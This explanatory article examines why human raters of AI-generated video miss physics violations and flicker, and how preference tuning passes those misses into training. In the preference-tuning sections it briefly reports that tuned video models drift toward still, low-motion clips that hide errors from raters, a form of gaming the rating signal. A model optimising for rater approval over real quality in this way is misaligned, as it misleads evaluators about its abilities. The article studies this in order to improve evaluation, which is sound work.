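# How human raters miss physics errors and temporal inconsistency in generated video, and what preference tuning does with the errors they miss

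## What do raters of generated video judge, and what can go wrong in a clip?

A text-to-video model is a program that produces a short clip from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1 and Kuaishou's Kling 2.5. Their clips last a few seconds and can pass for camera footage, but they often contain physics violations, which are events that could not happen in the real world. For example, a drawer shuts with nothing pushing it, or a block of ice swells as it melts.

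The firms that build video models pay people to watch and rate clips. Developers use the ratings to compare models and to train them further towards the kind of clip people prefer. An error that raters miss can therefore go uncounted in the comparison and uncorrected in training. However, in *Physion-Eval* (2026), a study of clips from five recent models, Zhang, Jing and colleagues found that untrained viewers notice many physics violations in clips that automatic judges score as realistic.

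### From noise to frames

Most current models work by diffusion: they turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers do to such models after the main round of training, describes the usual design. An encoder compresses each training video into a much smaller block of numbers, which covers both the picture and how it changes over time. The training program mixes noise into that block and passes the result, together with a caption, to a neural network. The network predicts how to get back to the clean version and is scored on how close its prediction is. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, guided by the prompt at each step, until a clean block remains. A decoder then turns the block into frames.

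Nowhere in this loop is there a list of objects, a mass, a force, or a rule that water keeps its volume. In most of these models the frames take shape together, so the program does not compute frame 40 from frame 39 as a physics simulator would. A cup stays on the table from one moment to the next because cups stayed on tables in the training videos. (A smaller family of models builds a clip piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. It has no physics engine either.)

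Zhang and colleagues suggest two likely reasons why physics violations persist even as the pictures get better. The first is that the training score measures how well the network reconstructs appearances and has no term for breaking physical laws. A puddle that grows by a tenth may well worsen that score less than a face with a smeared edge. The second is that internet video is full of common motions and cinematic cuts but has few plain shots in which one thing visibly acts on another.

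The models still learn much regular motion this way. In the same study, they produced convincing flames and sunsets, which require only rough patterns over time. They had trouble with contact and irreversible changes. An object under a hydraulic press partly recovered its shape, and clips of a dropped plate and of food being cut ended with intact objects and merged pieces. Li and colleagues report that after their main training, models tend to produce still scenes and very small movements, because less motion leaves fewer chances for a visible error.

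### What goes wrong in a clip

Whether a clip violates physics is a separate question from whether it is synthetic. Real footage of melting ice played backwards shows water refreezing for no reason, while a synthetic clip can have no errors. Recognising an error mostly takes physical commonsense, meaning people's expectations of everyday objects and materials without having studied physics. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless hired ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees to check their clips, and they found at least one error in 83.3 percent of third-person clips and 93.5 percent of first-person clips. All the prompts described a physical process, so the share of clips with errors may be lower for everyday prompts.

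Their notes describe a clip in which a hydraulic press squeezes a frosted cucumber and, at 3.8 seconds, cucumber pulp appears from nowhere at the head of the press. This is an object permanence failure, in which something appears, disappears, duplicates or changes identity without a cause. In another clip, a purple item in an open drawer flips over twice with no force acting on it, and the drawer closes by itself at 4.1 seconds. These are examples of impossible motion, which also includes objects that hover and solids that pass through each other.

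The swelling ice violates conservation, since melting cannot add material. The same block also sprays water with no visible source, an effect without a cause. An effect can also come before its cause. In a clip of a gunshot, the target breaks at about a tenth of a second, before the bullet reaches it. One clip often has several errors. In the gunshot clip, the solid target also breaks into liquid fragments.

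In a temporal inconsistency, an object stays in view and remains the same object, but its texture, shape or fine detail changes from frame to frame without a cause. For example, the tiles on a wall might rearrange themselves as the camera moves past. When the change is fast and repeated, the viewer sees flicker. These errors are rarely distinct events that a viewer could describe afterwards, but they were among the most common failures that the experts recorded in both third-person and first-person clips.

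### How people rate clips

In the simplest format, raters choose between two clips made from the same prompt. Many teams also let raters answer "same", so that they don't have to invent a preference. In another common format, raters score each clip on its own from 1 to 5. Public voting arenas are websites where visitors compare pairs of clips from competing models and vote, and their votes produce a ranking. Visitors judge the clips by whatever criteria they happen to have.

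Teams that want more detail ask raters several questions instead of one. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest rating effort described here, used twelve models to produce 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts and arranged the clips into 182,000 pairs. For each pair, professional annotators chose a winner or declared a tie separately on visual quality, motion quality and semantic adherence, which is the extent to which a clip shows what its prompt describes. They also scored each clip from 1 to 5. The pairwise choices were more useful for training than the scores, since a rater can give two clips a 4 and still prefer one of them.

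Physics is a small part of this scheme. The guidelines list six points under motion quality, and one of them is agreement with natural physical laws. The other five are stability between frames, graceful movement, clean edges during motion, motion that is easy to make out, and enough movement to avoid a still scene. Raters weigh all six points to choose a single winner.

Other schemes give physics a similar share of the judgment. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) describes Video-Bench, a collection of 8,799 clips rated on five dimensions of how well they match the prompt and four of video quality. Physical plausibility falls under video quality, along with how good the clip looks. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) includes plausible motion in one of its three aspects of quality, but has its raters, who are artists, make a single overall comparison. *VisionReward*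 (2024) instead breaks the judgment into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. One of them is "Is the object's motion highly dynamic?", and the correct answer may be yes for a drawer that slams shut by itself.

### From ratings to a tuned model

A preference label is a record of which of two clips a rater chose. Preference tuning is further training on these labels, and developers do it in two main ways.

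The first method uses a reward model, a second network that predicts the score or choice a rater would give. Liu and colleagues built theirs on a small vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. They trained it to score the chosen clip above the rejected one and to give nearly equal scores to clips that raters had called a tie. On a separate test set, its choice for motion quality matched the human raters' choice in about 75 percent of pairs, excluding ties. That agreement is useful but loose, so a reward model adds its own mistakes to those of the raters. The reward model then scores the generator's clips in place of people, and training makes high-scoring clips more likely, with a penalty if the generator drifts too far from its starting point.

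Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. It shifts the generator towards the chosen clips and away from the rejected ones, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference.

In both cases the label records only which clip won, not that the winner had better lighting or that its ice gained volume in the third second. Reward models spread the problem further because researchers often reuse them to evaluate finished models, as Li and colleagues note. A gap in the original ratings can then affect both training and evaluation.

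### Four ways an error goes unrecorded

Li and colleagues write that training signals based on whole-clip judgments often miss sliding motion and objects that pass into one another. They attribute this to the coarseness of a single verdict. That is plausible, but errors can also be missed for other reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

A rater may not see an error. A target that shatters a moment before the bullet arrives is easy to miss at normal speed, and so is a background texture that shifts while an actor speaks in the foreground. Adding raters only partly solves this. Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge each sample and called in a reviewer when they disagreed. This protects well against one person's lapse, but if all three miss the same error, they agree and no reviewer is called in. A closer look at the clip helps more. The annotation tool in *Physion-Eval*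 offers slow-motion playback, and the experts had to mark each error to a tenth of a second, which forced them to search the clip instead of forming an impression of it.

A rater may also see the error and vote for the clip anyway. Suppose one clip of melting ice is beautifully lit but the block swells, and another is correct but blurred. A rater who prefers the first has made no mistake, because the question was which clip is better and physics is only part of that. Slow motion would change little here, because the rater has already seen the error. The remedy is to collect a separate score for physics and decide openly how much it should count, instead of leaving each rater to weigh it privately.

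An error can also go unrecorded because nobody asked raters about it. A rater who scores only semantic adherence should give the swelling ice full marks if the prompt was "a block of ice melts on a table". The violation may be easy to see and the rater may care about it, but the form has no place to record it. This gap is probably the cheapest to close, since adding a question costs less than new equipment or new raters, but someone has to think of the question beforehand.

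The last possibility is that the clip never shows the event in which an error could occur, whoever the rater is. If the prompt asks for a plate to fall and break, and the clip ends with the plate still in the air, even a careful expert will find no error in the breakage. Ratings can even favour such clips. Li and colleagues describe work on a method named DenseDPO, whose developers found that when two clips differ a lot in how much they move, annotators tend to pick the clean one in slow motion. Better eyesight and better questions about physics don't solve this problem. Someone has to check whether the event took place and how much the clip moves before counting the absence of errors in the clip's favour.

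These cases look alike in the data because each produces the same kind of label, which records the preferred clip but not the reason. Telling them apart requires an experiment. One way is to show viewers clips that definitely contain a physics violation and ask them directly whether what they see is physically realistic. Because the question is only about physics, viewers don't have to weigh realism against visual appeal, so whether they let a violation pass depends mostly on what they can see and how sure they need to be before they object.

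## How often do untrained viewers miss a physics error they are asked to find?

Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment with 16 untrained viewers from outside the research team. The viewers watched real and generated clips in shuffled order and judged whether each one looked physically realistic. The researchers had chosen generated clips that contained clear violations. Viewers accepted generated clips less often than real ones, by 24.9 to 37.1 percentage points for third-person clips and 48.4 to 61.8 points for first-person clips, depending on the model. So they probably still accepted roughly half of the flawed third-person clips.

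### How the study worked

For third-person scenes, the researchers took 1,734 real videos from WISA-80K, a public collection sorted by physical phenomenon, after removing reversed footage, animations and clips with cuts. For first-person scenes, they took 752 short clips from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of kitchen work filmed from the cook's viewpoint. They gave the opening frame of each video and a caption to the open-source model Wan 2.2 and four commercial models, Kling 2.5, Hailuo 2.3, Veo 3.1 Fast and Sora 2. Each generated clip therefore had a real counterpart that began with the same frame.

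For the viewer study, they sampled 1,500 of these real videos and kept the 1,121 whose generated versions showed clear violations. They cut the generated clips to between four and eight seconds and dropped the first 20 frames of all clips, real and generated, so that viewers couldn't identify a generated clip by its length or a faulty opening. All the clips had the same picture size and no sound. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene, so nobody could find a violation by comparing the two.

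Half of the clips in the mix were real. Viewers were told to answer "realistic" unless they saw a clear error, so doubtful clips were to be marked realistic. For each model, viewers judged 100 third-person and 100 first-person clips from the mix. The study collected over 12,000 judgments, but from a small number of people, who made about 750 each. By the five-hundredth clip, a viewer may be more practised or more tired than an ordinary viewer.

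### What Youden's J measures

A viewer who rejected every clip would catch every violation and be no use to anyone. To allow for this, the researchers used Youden's J, an index that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Here it is the share of real clips that viewers judge realistic minus the share of generated clips that they judge realistic:

J = (real clips accepted) − (generated clips accepted)

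Suppose viewers accept 90 percent of the real clips and 65 percent of the generated ones. J is then 25 points. If they accept both kinds equally often, J is zero, whether they are guessing or waving everything through. To reach 100 they would have to accept every real clip and reject every generated one. (The researchers count negative values as zero.)

J is the percentage of real clips that viewers accept minus the percentage of flawed clips they accept, so the same J can go with very different miss rates. A J of 25 could come from trusting viewers who accept 90 percent of real clips and 65 percent of flawed ones, or from suspicious viewers who accept only 60 percent of real clips and 35 percent of flawed ones.

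Kling 2.5 had the lowest J in both views. The table shows how many flawed clips viewers would have missed under different assumptions about real footage, calculated from Kling 2.5's two values and the highest value in each view.

| Clips | J (points) | Flawed clips accepted if viewers accept 80% of real clips | If they accept 90% | If they accept 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person, lowest J (Kling 2.5) | 24.9 | 55.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
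| Third-person, highest J | 37.1 | 42.9% | 52.9% | 62.9% |
| First-person, lowest J (Kling 2.5) | 48.4 | 31.6% | 41.6% | 51.6% |
| First-person, highest J | 61.8 | 18.2% | 28.2% | 38.2% |

The last column is an upper limit, because viewers can accept at most 100% of the real clips. However many real clips they accepted, they rejected at least a quarter of Kling's flawed third-person clips.

Viewers probably rejected some of those clips without noticing the violation. They gave verdicts without reasons, and someone who wrongly rejects a tenth of real clips will presumably reject some flawed clips for equally mistaken reasons. To estimate how often viewers noticed the violation, suppose they did so in a share *d* of the flawed clips and treated the rest like real footage. The share of generated clips they accept is then (1 − *d*) times the share of real clips they accept, which gives *d* =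 J ÷ (real clips accepted). If viewers accept 90 percent of real clips, they notice the violation in about 28 percent of Kling's third-person clips and about 69 percent of the first-person clips from the model with the highest first-person J.

### Did the viewers detect errors reliably?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people "reliably detect physical inconsistencies". Their results support this in the sense that, averaged over enough judgments, untrained viewers can tell footage with clear violations from footage without them. J was well above zero for all five models in both views, while the best of the ten automatic judges they tested reached only 19.1 points for third-person clips and 9.8 for first-person clips.

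Even so, a single viewer may not usually catch a given violation. If viewers missed only a fifth of Kling's flawed third-person clips, they must also have rejected more than half of the real footage, which is hard to believe because they were told to let doubtful cases pass. It seems more likely that they accepted between 80 and 90 percent of real clips, though that range is an assumption. In that case, they would have accepted between 43 and 65 percent of flawed third-person clips, depending on the model, and between 18 and 42 percent of flawed first-person clips.

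Taking a majority vote among several viewers would not reduce the error rate in the worst case, Kling's third-person clips. If each of three viewers independently accepts 65 percent of the flawed clips, a majority accepts about 72 percent, because voting amplifies whichever answer is already more common. If each accepts 42 percent of Kling's flawed first-person clips, a majority accepts about 38 percent. Real viewers' answers are not independent, since people tend to find the same violations hard to see.

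These estimates may make the viewers look worse than they were, partly because viewers were told to accept doubtful clips. A viewer who thought a pan moved oddly but wasn't certain was supposed to answer "realistic", so the accepted clips include some errors that people half noticed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their results conservative upper bounds on how realistic the clips looked. With stricter instructions, viewers would have caught more violations, but they would also have rejected more real clips, so J might not have risen.

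The trimming could also have removed some of the errors. The researchers say they screened the clips and then shortened them, but they mention no second check. At 24 to 30 frames per second, 20 frames last about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. In the gunshot clip, the target breaks at a tenth of a second, so a cut of that length would remove the break but leave the liquid fragments. If trimming removed a clip's only violation, viewers who accepted the clip would have judged it correctly rather than missed an error.

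This probably affects a minority of clips. An appendix to the study lists the errors in four clips, most of them with times. Only the gunshot clip has a separately timed error in the first second, and the other timed errors come at 1.3 seconds or later. Many clips also have more than one error. If a cut at four seconds removed the drawer that closes by itself, the purple item would still flip over twice before then.

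We can estimate how much trimming could matter by again assuming that viewers accept 90 percent of real clips, and that they accept clips left with no violations at the same rate. If trimming had removed every violation from a tenth of Kling's third-person clips, viewers would still have accepted 62 percent of the rest, compared with 65 percent of the full set. For acceptance of the remaining clips to be as low as 50 percent, trimming would have had to remove every violation from more than a third of the full set.

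J may instead overstate how often viewers noticed the errors. *PhysicalRealismBench*, a test by the AI company Reka of whether vision-language models can find physics violations, criticises the study's comparison of real with generated clips because the two differ in much more than physics. A judge may reject a clip because it looks generated and never notice the violation. Reka's criticism concerns the study's tests of automatic judges, but the human viewers faced the same comparison. If overly smooth skin made some of them suspicious, J counts them as having noticed errors they did not see. The fixed picture size and the missing opening frames remove some of these clues but not the general look of a clip.

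A third group, of generated clips without violations, would show whether J fairly measures how well viewers notice violations. If viewers accepted these clips less often than real footage, part of J would reflect dislike of the synthetic look. Reka gets a similar control from a physics simulator, which renders each scene twice, once correctly and once with a single violation added, so that nothing else differs. Reka has published results on these pairs for automatic judges but not for people.

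The evidence that viewers miss many violations is therefore strong for third-person clips, because neither lenient instructions nor trimming seems likely to explain an acceptance rate near or above one half. The evidence is weaker for first-person clips, where most viewers probably caught most of the clear violations, and some of the remaining acceptances may be due to trimming or to viewers being unsure.

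### Detection by viewpoint, phenomenon and speed

The lowest J for first-person clips is 11 points above the highest for third-person clips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to produce a consistent first-person scene because they have had less first-person footage to learn from and the camera moves more in it. If so, viewers did better on first-person clips because the models made more obvious mistakes in them.

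The same uncertainty affects the comparison between phenomena. In third-person clips, viewers did best with rigid-body motion and solids that change shape, and worse with optics and heat-related processes such as melting. In first-person clips, they did best with cutting, breaking, mixing and folding, and worse with heating, friction, and the flow of liquids and grains. The researchers think violations in the harder groups are less visible or take more specialist knowledge to recognise. That is plausible, but a low J could also mean that the models' errors in that group were smaller.

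A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the speed and force of the events in each clip from 0 to 2, relative to what is normal for that phenomenon. Three physics researchers independently scored 335 third-person clips, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.74 for speed and 0.72 for force. This agreement is good, but not close enough to trust the score for any single clip.

J rose with speed for all three models in this analysis, probably because models handle fast change badly and produce larger errors, which more than make up for the shorter viewing time. This does not show that people detect errors better at higher speeds. Testing that would require showing viewers the same violation at different speeds. J rose steadily with force for Veo 3.1 Fast, but not for Kling 2.5 or Sora 2.

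### What trained annotators found

The 90 expert annotators in the same project completed six training sessions, and the 38 who did best became senior annotators. Two people examined each clip independently, and a senior annotator then reviewed their notes and settled any disagreements. The annotators used slow-motion playback to help time each error, and recorded its category, a written explanation and a severity from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (severe and clearly implausible).

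The table gives their results for 8,491 third-person and 2,453 first-person clips. "Errors" includes temporal inconsistencies as well as physics violations.

| Model | Third-person clips with an error | Errors per clip | Mean severity | First-person clips with an error | Errors per clip | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 1.15 | 2.69 | 96.4% | 1.42 | 3.05 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 1.32 | 3.01 | 97.5% | 1.69 | 3.37 |
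| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 1.21 | 2.88 | 96.6% | 1.23 | 2.81 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 1.42 | 3.61 | 92.0% | 1.92 | 3.86 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 1.32 | 3.33 | 83.5% | 1.56 | 3.49 |
| All models | 83.3% | 1.28 | 3.10 | 93.5% | 1.56 | 3.32 |

The experts' 83.3 percent and the viewers' J of 24.9 to 37.1 measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of errors that only experts can see. The experts' figure is the share of all annotated clips that contained an error, so it mostly measures how often the models fail. J measures how differently viewers treated real footage and the generated clips, which had already passed a screening for clear violations.

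The two groups also had different tasks. Experts could record barely noticeable errors, which viewers were supposed to ignore. The experts' categories included textures that change from frame to frame, but a viewer might well see a wall shimmer and not consider it a physics error. The annotation guidelines also describe clips with sound, whereas the viewers watched silent clips.

The protocol also doesn't describe any real clips mixed in with those the experts annotated, so we can't calculate J for the experts or know how often they would have reported a fault in real footage. The senior reviewer offers some protection against false alarms, but people who know that every clip is generated and are told to look for errors may report a few that aren't there. A fair comparison would show both groups the same trimmed clips, with real footage mixed in, and give them the same rule for doubtful cases.

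Together, the two studies still show that a model can make errors more often than its rivals and have viewers notice them less. The experts found an error in 96.4 percent of Kling 2.5's first-person clips, against 83.5 percent for Wan 2.2, yet viewers had more trouble telling Kling's flawed first-person clips from real footage than any other model's. This may be partly because Kling's errors were milder, since the experts gave them the second-lowest average severity. Its polished look may also have made viewers less suspicious, and Reka's objection doesn't rule this out.

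Developers have since replaced several of these models. *Ego2Act* (October 2026), a test of first-person video, uses Kling v3 Pro and Wan 2.7. If newer models make fewer but subtler errors, viewers may miss a larger share than they did in this study.

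## Which errors can people see, and why do others escape them?

Viewers in the *Physion-Eval* study did better on moving solids than on melting or optics, but the models may simply have made larger errors with moving solids. To find out which errors are hard to see, researchers need to either measure the error without relying on human viewers or insert one into the clip themselves. They have done both for moving objects. Much of the explanation for why people miss vanishing objects and changing surfaces comes from older research on attention.

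### Wrong motion

*Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Morpheus, a test that measures motion in generated clips directly. The researchers filmed about 130 simple experiments, including dropped balls, swinging pendulums and colliding metal spheres, and had video models continue each scene from its opening frame or frames. A tracking program then recorded the position of the moving object's centre in every frame. They discarded clips in which the object vanished, multiplied or barely moved, and gave the rest two scores.

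The dynamical score measures how well the path fits the equation of motion. For a ball dropped from rest, the equation has two parts, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

horizontal velocity = 0

vertical acceleration = −g

A small neural network learns a smooth path for the ball. Its training penalises distance from the tracked positions and also penalises any departure from the equation, so the fitted path is a compromise between what the ball did in the clip and what a falling ball should do. The score depends on how far apart the tracked and fitted paths are:

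dynamical score = 1 − (mean squared distance between the paths ÷ variance of the tracked path)

The score is close to 1 if the ball falls as gravity requires, and 0 if the fitted path does no better than a guess that the ball stays at its average position.

The physical invariance score is about quantities that should stay constant. For the falling ball, these are its energy, its acceleration and its horizontal momentum. The ball's mass doesn't change, so the program can leave it out and calculate energy per unit of mass:

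E/m = ½(vx² + vy²) + gy

Here vx and vy are the horizontal and vertical velocities and y is the height. As the ball falls, gy shrinks and the velocity term grows by the same amount, so the total should not change. The program calculates it for each frame and turns its variation into a score:

invariance score = 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation ÷ mean)

A perfectly constant quantity scores 1. Real recordings scored 0.96 to 0.99 on the dynamical score and at least 0.90 on the invariance score.

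Three judges rated 65 generated clips for physical plausibility from 1 to 5. Tragoudaras and colleagues dropped the clips that either the automatic filter or a majority of the judges rejected as outright failures, then compared the ratings of the remaining 42 with their dynamical and invariance scores. The judges' ranking agreed closely with the dynamical score. The rank correlation was 0.768, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the invariance score was −0.157, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.32). The researchers conclude that people readily perceive whether motion looks right but "cannot reliably detect violations of physical invariants".

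The claim about motion is well supported. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval for the first correlation is about 0.60 to 0.87, which is wide but far from zero. The interval for the second is about −0.44 to 0.15, which rules out a strong preference for clips with high invariance scores, but not a weak one.

The missing correlation does not by itself show what people can detect. Noisy ratings are unlikely to be the main reason for it, because the same ratings followed the dynamical score closely. The invariance score is a more likely cause. The program calculates it in a sliding window a quarter of the track's length and keeps only the best result. The researchers do this because real impacts make the measurements jump, but the judges watched the whole clip. A ball that falls smoothly for a while and then lurches sideways can keep a high score, even though no sensible judge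 would ignore the lurch. Scoring the full tracks left the ranking of the video models almost unchanged, but that check did not compare the scores with human ratings.

The formula also changes when the mean is less than ten times the standard deviation. The program then stops dividing by the mean and uses the standard deviation alone, which depends on the units of measurement. As a result, two clips with nearly the same proportional variation can get quite different scores.

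Constancy is also a weak requirement. A ball that sinks one metre at a steady two metres per second, as if through syrup, has constant (zero) acceleration and constant horizontal momentum, so it gets a perfect score on both. Its energy falls steadily, but over the first quarter of the drop the standard deviation is only about 7 percent of the mean (measuring height from the table), which gives a score of about 0.94. The dynamical score is only slightly lower, at 0.90, because a path that follows gravity exactly can pass close to the ball's. Many people would probably still find the ball's motion odd.

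A ball that bounces higher than the point it fell from has gained energy from nowhere, and most people would probably notice. Morpheus could still give that clip a high score, because it checks a falling ball's energy only between bounces. The results therefore show only that people's ratings don't follow this particular measure of constancy. Whether people can see violations of conservation is still open. Showing them pairs of clips that differ only in energy would test this.

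Many such violations are probably still hard to see. A viewer cannot see an object's mass, the friction under it or how hard someone pushed it, and all of these affect its path. Tragoudaras and colleagues compared pairs of real recordings of the same kind of launch and found that the objects' overlap in space and time was only 0.010 out of 1, so paths that barely overlap can both be physically correct. Someone who sees a generated ball slow down too soon can therefore suppose that the floor is rough.

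*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) reports large errors in models trained on clips of five coloured balls colliding in a frictionless box, where a simulator can calculate the correct motion exactly. To check a generated frame, the researchers took the balls' positions and velocities from five frames earlier, ran the simulator forward and measured how far the generated balls were from where they should have been. Some models produced all the frames together, while others worked through the clip in order, in blocks or in single steps. The box was 10 units wide and each ball 1.4 units across. For the larger models and the longest clips, the average error was 0.88 units when the frames were produced together, 0.72 with the largest blocks and 0.61 with single steps, which is around half a ball's width.

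Twenty-one volunteers watched pairs of clips side by side and chose the one that looked more physically plausible, making 441 choices in all. They strongly preferred clips made in order, whether in single steps or in blocks, to clips made all at once, but preferred single steps to blocks only moderately. These preferences match the measured errors, but the researchers had picked pairs with a large difference in error. The models' typical failures also include balls that pass through each other, split in two, merge or swap colours, which are easier to spot than a slightly wrong angle. The volunteers also saw a better clip beside the worse one, unlike raters who score clips one at a time.

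Finding the smallest error that people notice takes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers add measured errors to natural motion. Animators had a practical reason to do this long before generated video. A game has to respond at once and can't always calculate every collision exactly, so O'Sullivan and Dingliana (2001), in *Collisions and perception*, examined how cutting the calculation short affects the viewer's impression. Later experiments, summarised in *FauxThrow* (2022), found that a collision is less believable when objects react after a delay or when the angle or amount of momentum is wrong, and that the viewpoint also affects believability.

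Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to recorded human jumps. People noticed errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. The difference between acceleration and deceleration may be because air resistance could slow a jumper in mid-air, while nothing visible could speed one up, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

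Tolerance also depends on what seems to have caused the motion. Vicovaro and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, changed the speed at which a ball left an animated thrower's hand, and then replaced the thrower with a ramp. With the ramp, viewers tolerated a ball that was too slow better than one that was too fast, but with the human thrower the reverse was true. People apparently judge the flight by the effort or slope they have just seen as well as by gravity. Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, found that viewers were more sensitive to some errors in flight when the character looked more human. They suspected that seeing the character prepare for the jump helped.

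So a physics score that treats errors of equal size as equally bad will not match what people see, even if its measurements are perfect. The setting also matters. Reitsma and O'Sullivan reported in 2009 that people tolerate some collision errors more in realistic scenarios. If this holds for generated video, better-looking scenery could make the same wrong motion easier to accept, which may partly explain why the *Physion-Eval* viewers had so much trouble with Kling 2.5.

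### Objects that vanish or change

People are often better than software at spotting an object that disappears from a simple scene. The Morpheus judges rejected 20 of the 65 clips as outright failures. The automatic filter caught only nine of those, and it also rejected three clips the judges had accepted. Among the clips the researchers discarded, the most common problem was an object that failed to move, followed by objects that disappeared and objects that duplicated.

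These scenes had one or two objects and nothing in front of them. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when something blocks the view. Its clips were made in a game engine in matched sets of four. In the simplest case, a clip begins with one or two objects, a screen rises to hide them, and the screen drops to show one or two objects. The number stays the same in two clips and changes in the other two. All four use the same frames in different orders, so viewers can find the impossible ones only by remembering what came before. The possible and impossible clips also look equally artificial, which avoids the problem Reka raised about comparing real with generated footage.

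Each of 540 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched 40 clips and rated their plausibility from 1 to 6. The instructions warned that some clips showed events that could not happen in the real world, but didn't specify what kind. The table gives the error rates. Guessing would produce a rate of about 50 percent.

| Impossible event | Errors when it happens in plain view | Errors when it happens behind a screen |
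|---|---|---|
| An object appears or disappears | 18% | 30% |
| An object changes shape | 22% | 30% |
| An object jumps to another point on its path | 28% | 47% |

Hiding the event made every kind of error harder to detect. When a moving object jumped along its path behind a screen, the error rate was 51 to 52 percent, no better than guessing, compared with 39 percent for stationary objects. To notice that a rolling ball has come out too early, a viewer has to judge its speed before it disappears and then time its return, whereas noticing a missing ball only requires remembering that there was one.

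Riochet and colleagues attribute the errors to limited attention. They suggest that people compared the number of objects at the start and the end, and so missed objects that vanished and came back in between. The results only partly support this. If tracking too many objects were the main problem, errors should rise steeply as objects are added, but when objects appeared or disappeared behind the screen, the error rate was 28 percent with one object and 32 percent with three. Temporary disappearances also fooled people only slightly more often than permanent ones (30 percent against 29 percent for moving objects). Poor memory for hidden objects, or poor timing, would explain the pattern about as well.

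Some of the viewers' mistakes probably had nothing to do with physics. Even when a stationary object appeared or vanished in plain view, people got 12 percent of the answers wrong. They earned a dollar for about seven minutes of work, and some may not have been watching closely. Professional raters may watch more closely, but they also judge far more clips.

Objects in generated video are often hidden by other things, as when a hand passes in front of a cup or a person walks past a shelf. A model with no list of the objects in a scene can easily lose track of the cup while the hand covers it, and viewers are least likely to notice a change that happens then. This kind of error may therefore be both common and hard to detect.

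### Change blindness and flicker

People can also miss an event in plain view. In 1997, the psychologists Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark showed people a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, with a blank screen in between for less than a tenth of a second. The change could be large, such as an object vanishing or moving. Yet people who were searching for it often needed many alternations to find it, a failure called change blindness. Without the blank screen, they found the change almost at once.

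The usual explanation is that a sudden change produces a small burst of motion, which draws the eye to that spot. A blank screen produces such bursts everywhere, so the one from the change no longer stands out. The viewer then has to examine the picture piece by piece, and can notice a change only in something they attended to and remembered. Consistent with this, Rensink and his colleagues found that people spotted changes faster in objects that were important to the scene, or when a word told them what to look for. The changes were visible all along, so poor eyesight doesn't explain why people missed them.

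A cut between camera shots can hide a change much as the blank screen does. In another 1997 experiment, Daniel Levin and Daniel Simons showed people a short film in which a different actor took over the only role after a cut, and most viewers didn't report the change. Slow changes can escape notice without any interruption. Simons and two colleagues found in 2000 that people often missed an object fading out of a picture or a colour shifting over about 12 seconds.

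These experiments used photographs and ordinary film, so applying them to generated clips takes some guesswork. They suggest that people will usually notice a cup that suddenly vanishes from a still table, because nothing else draws attention away from it. The same cup could vanish unnoticed during a cut, a fast camera move or an explosion elsewhere in the picture. A shirt pattern that drifts over several seconds never produces a burst of motion strong enough to attract the eye. Raters could easily miss the change, even if the shirt ends up looking nothing like it did at the start, unless they compare the first and last frames side by side.

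Flicker is different because it keeps producing such bursts. In bright conditions, people are most sensitive to flicker at very roughly 10 cycles per second and stop seeing it at around 50 or 60. At 24 frames per second, the fastest possible flicker alternates with every frame. That is 12 cycles per second, which is close to the most visible rate, so flicker in a clip at this frame rate is never too fast to see.

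Flicker can be too faint or too fine to notice, though. People see a large patch that pulses in brightness much more easily than a fine texture that changes at the same rate. A whole wall that brightens and dims is hard to miss, but the grain of distant bricks can change in every frame without attracting attention. Nearby movement also makes flicker harder to see. If leaves are blowing, it's difficult to tell whether each one keeps its shape from one frame to the next. This may be partly why the *Physion-Eval* experts, who could slow the clips down, recorded so many temporal inconsistencies.

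A rater who sees the flicker may still not know what is wrong. When small changes happen all over a surface, people may notice a general shimmer without being able to name anything that changed. They might then reasonably give a low mark for picture quality, and the inconsistency would be recorded as a problem with how the video looks.

### Where people look

Most of these explanations involve attention, and eye movements give a rough record of it. In early animation research, *A model of collision perception for real-time animation* (O'Sullivan, Radach and Collins, 1999) used a collision's distance from where people are looking and the separation between the objects to predict how well people perceive the collision. It proposed that a program could use such predictions to decide which collisions to calculate carefully. *Real vs. Approximate Collisions*, by O'Sullivan and Dingliana, also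 tested the effect of distracting objects. Both projects assume that a program can be less accurate where nobody is looking.

Two eye-tracking studies from 2026 show where people look in generated clips. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, half of them real and half made with Veo 3.1. The real clips were physics demonstrations and professional footage of subjects such as wildlife and food, and each had a generated counterpart. People first watched 20 clips as they normally would and described each in a sentence, then watched 20 others and judged whether each was AI-generated.

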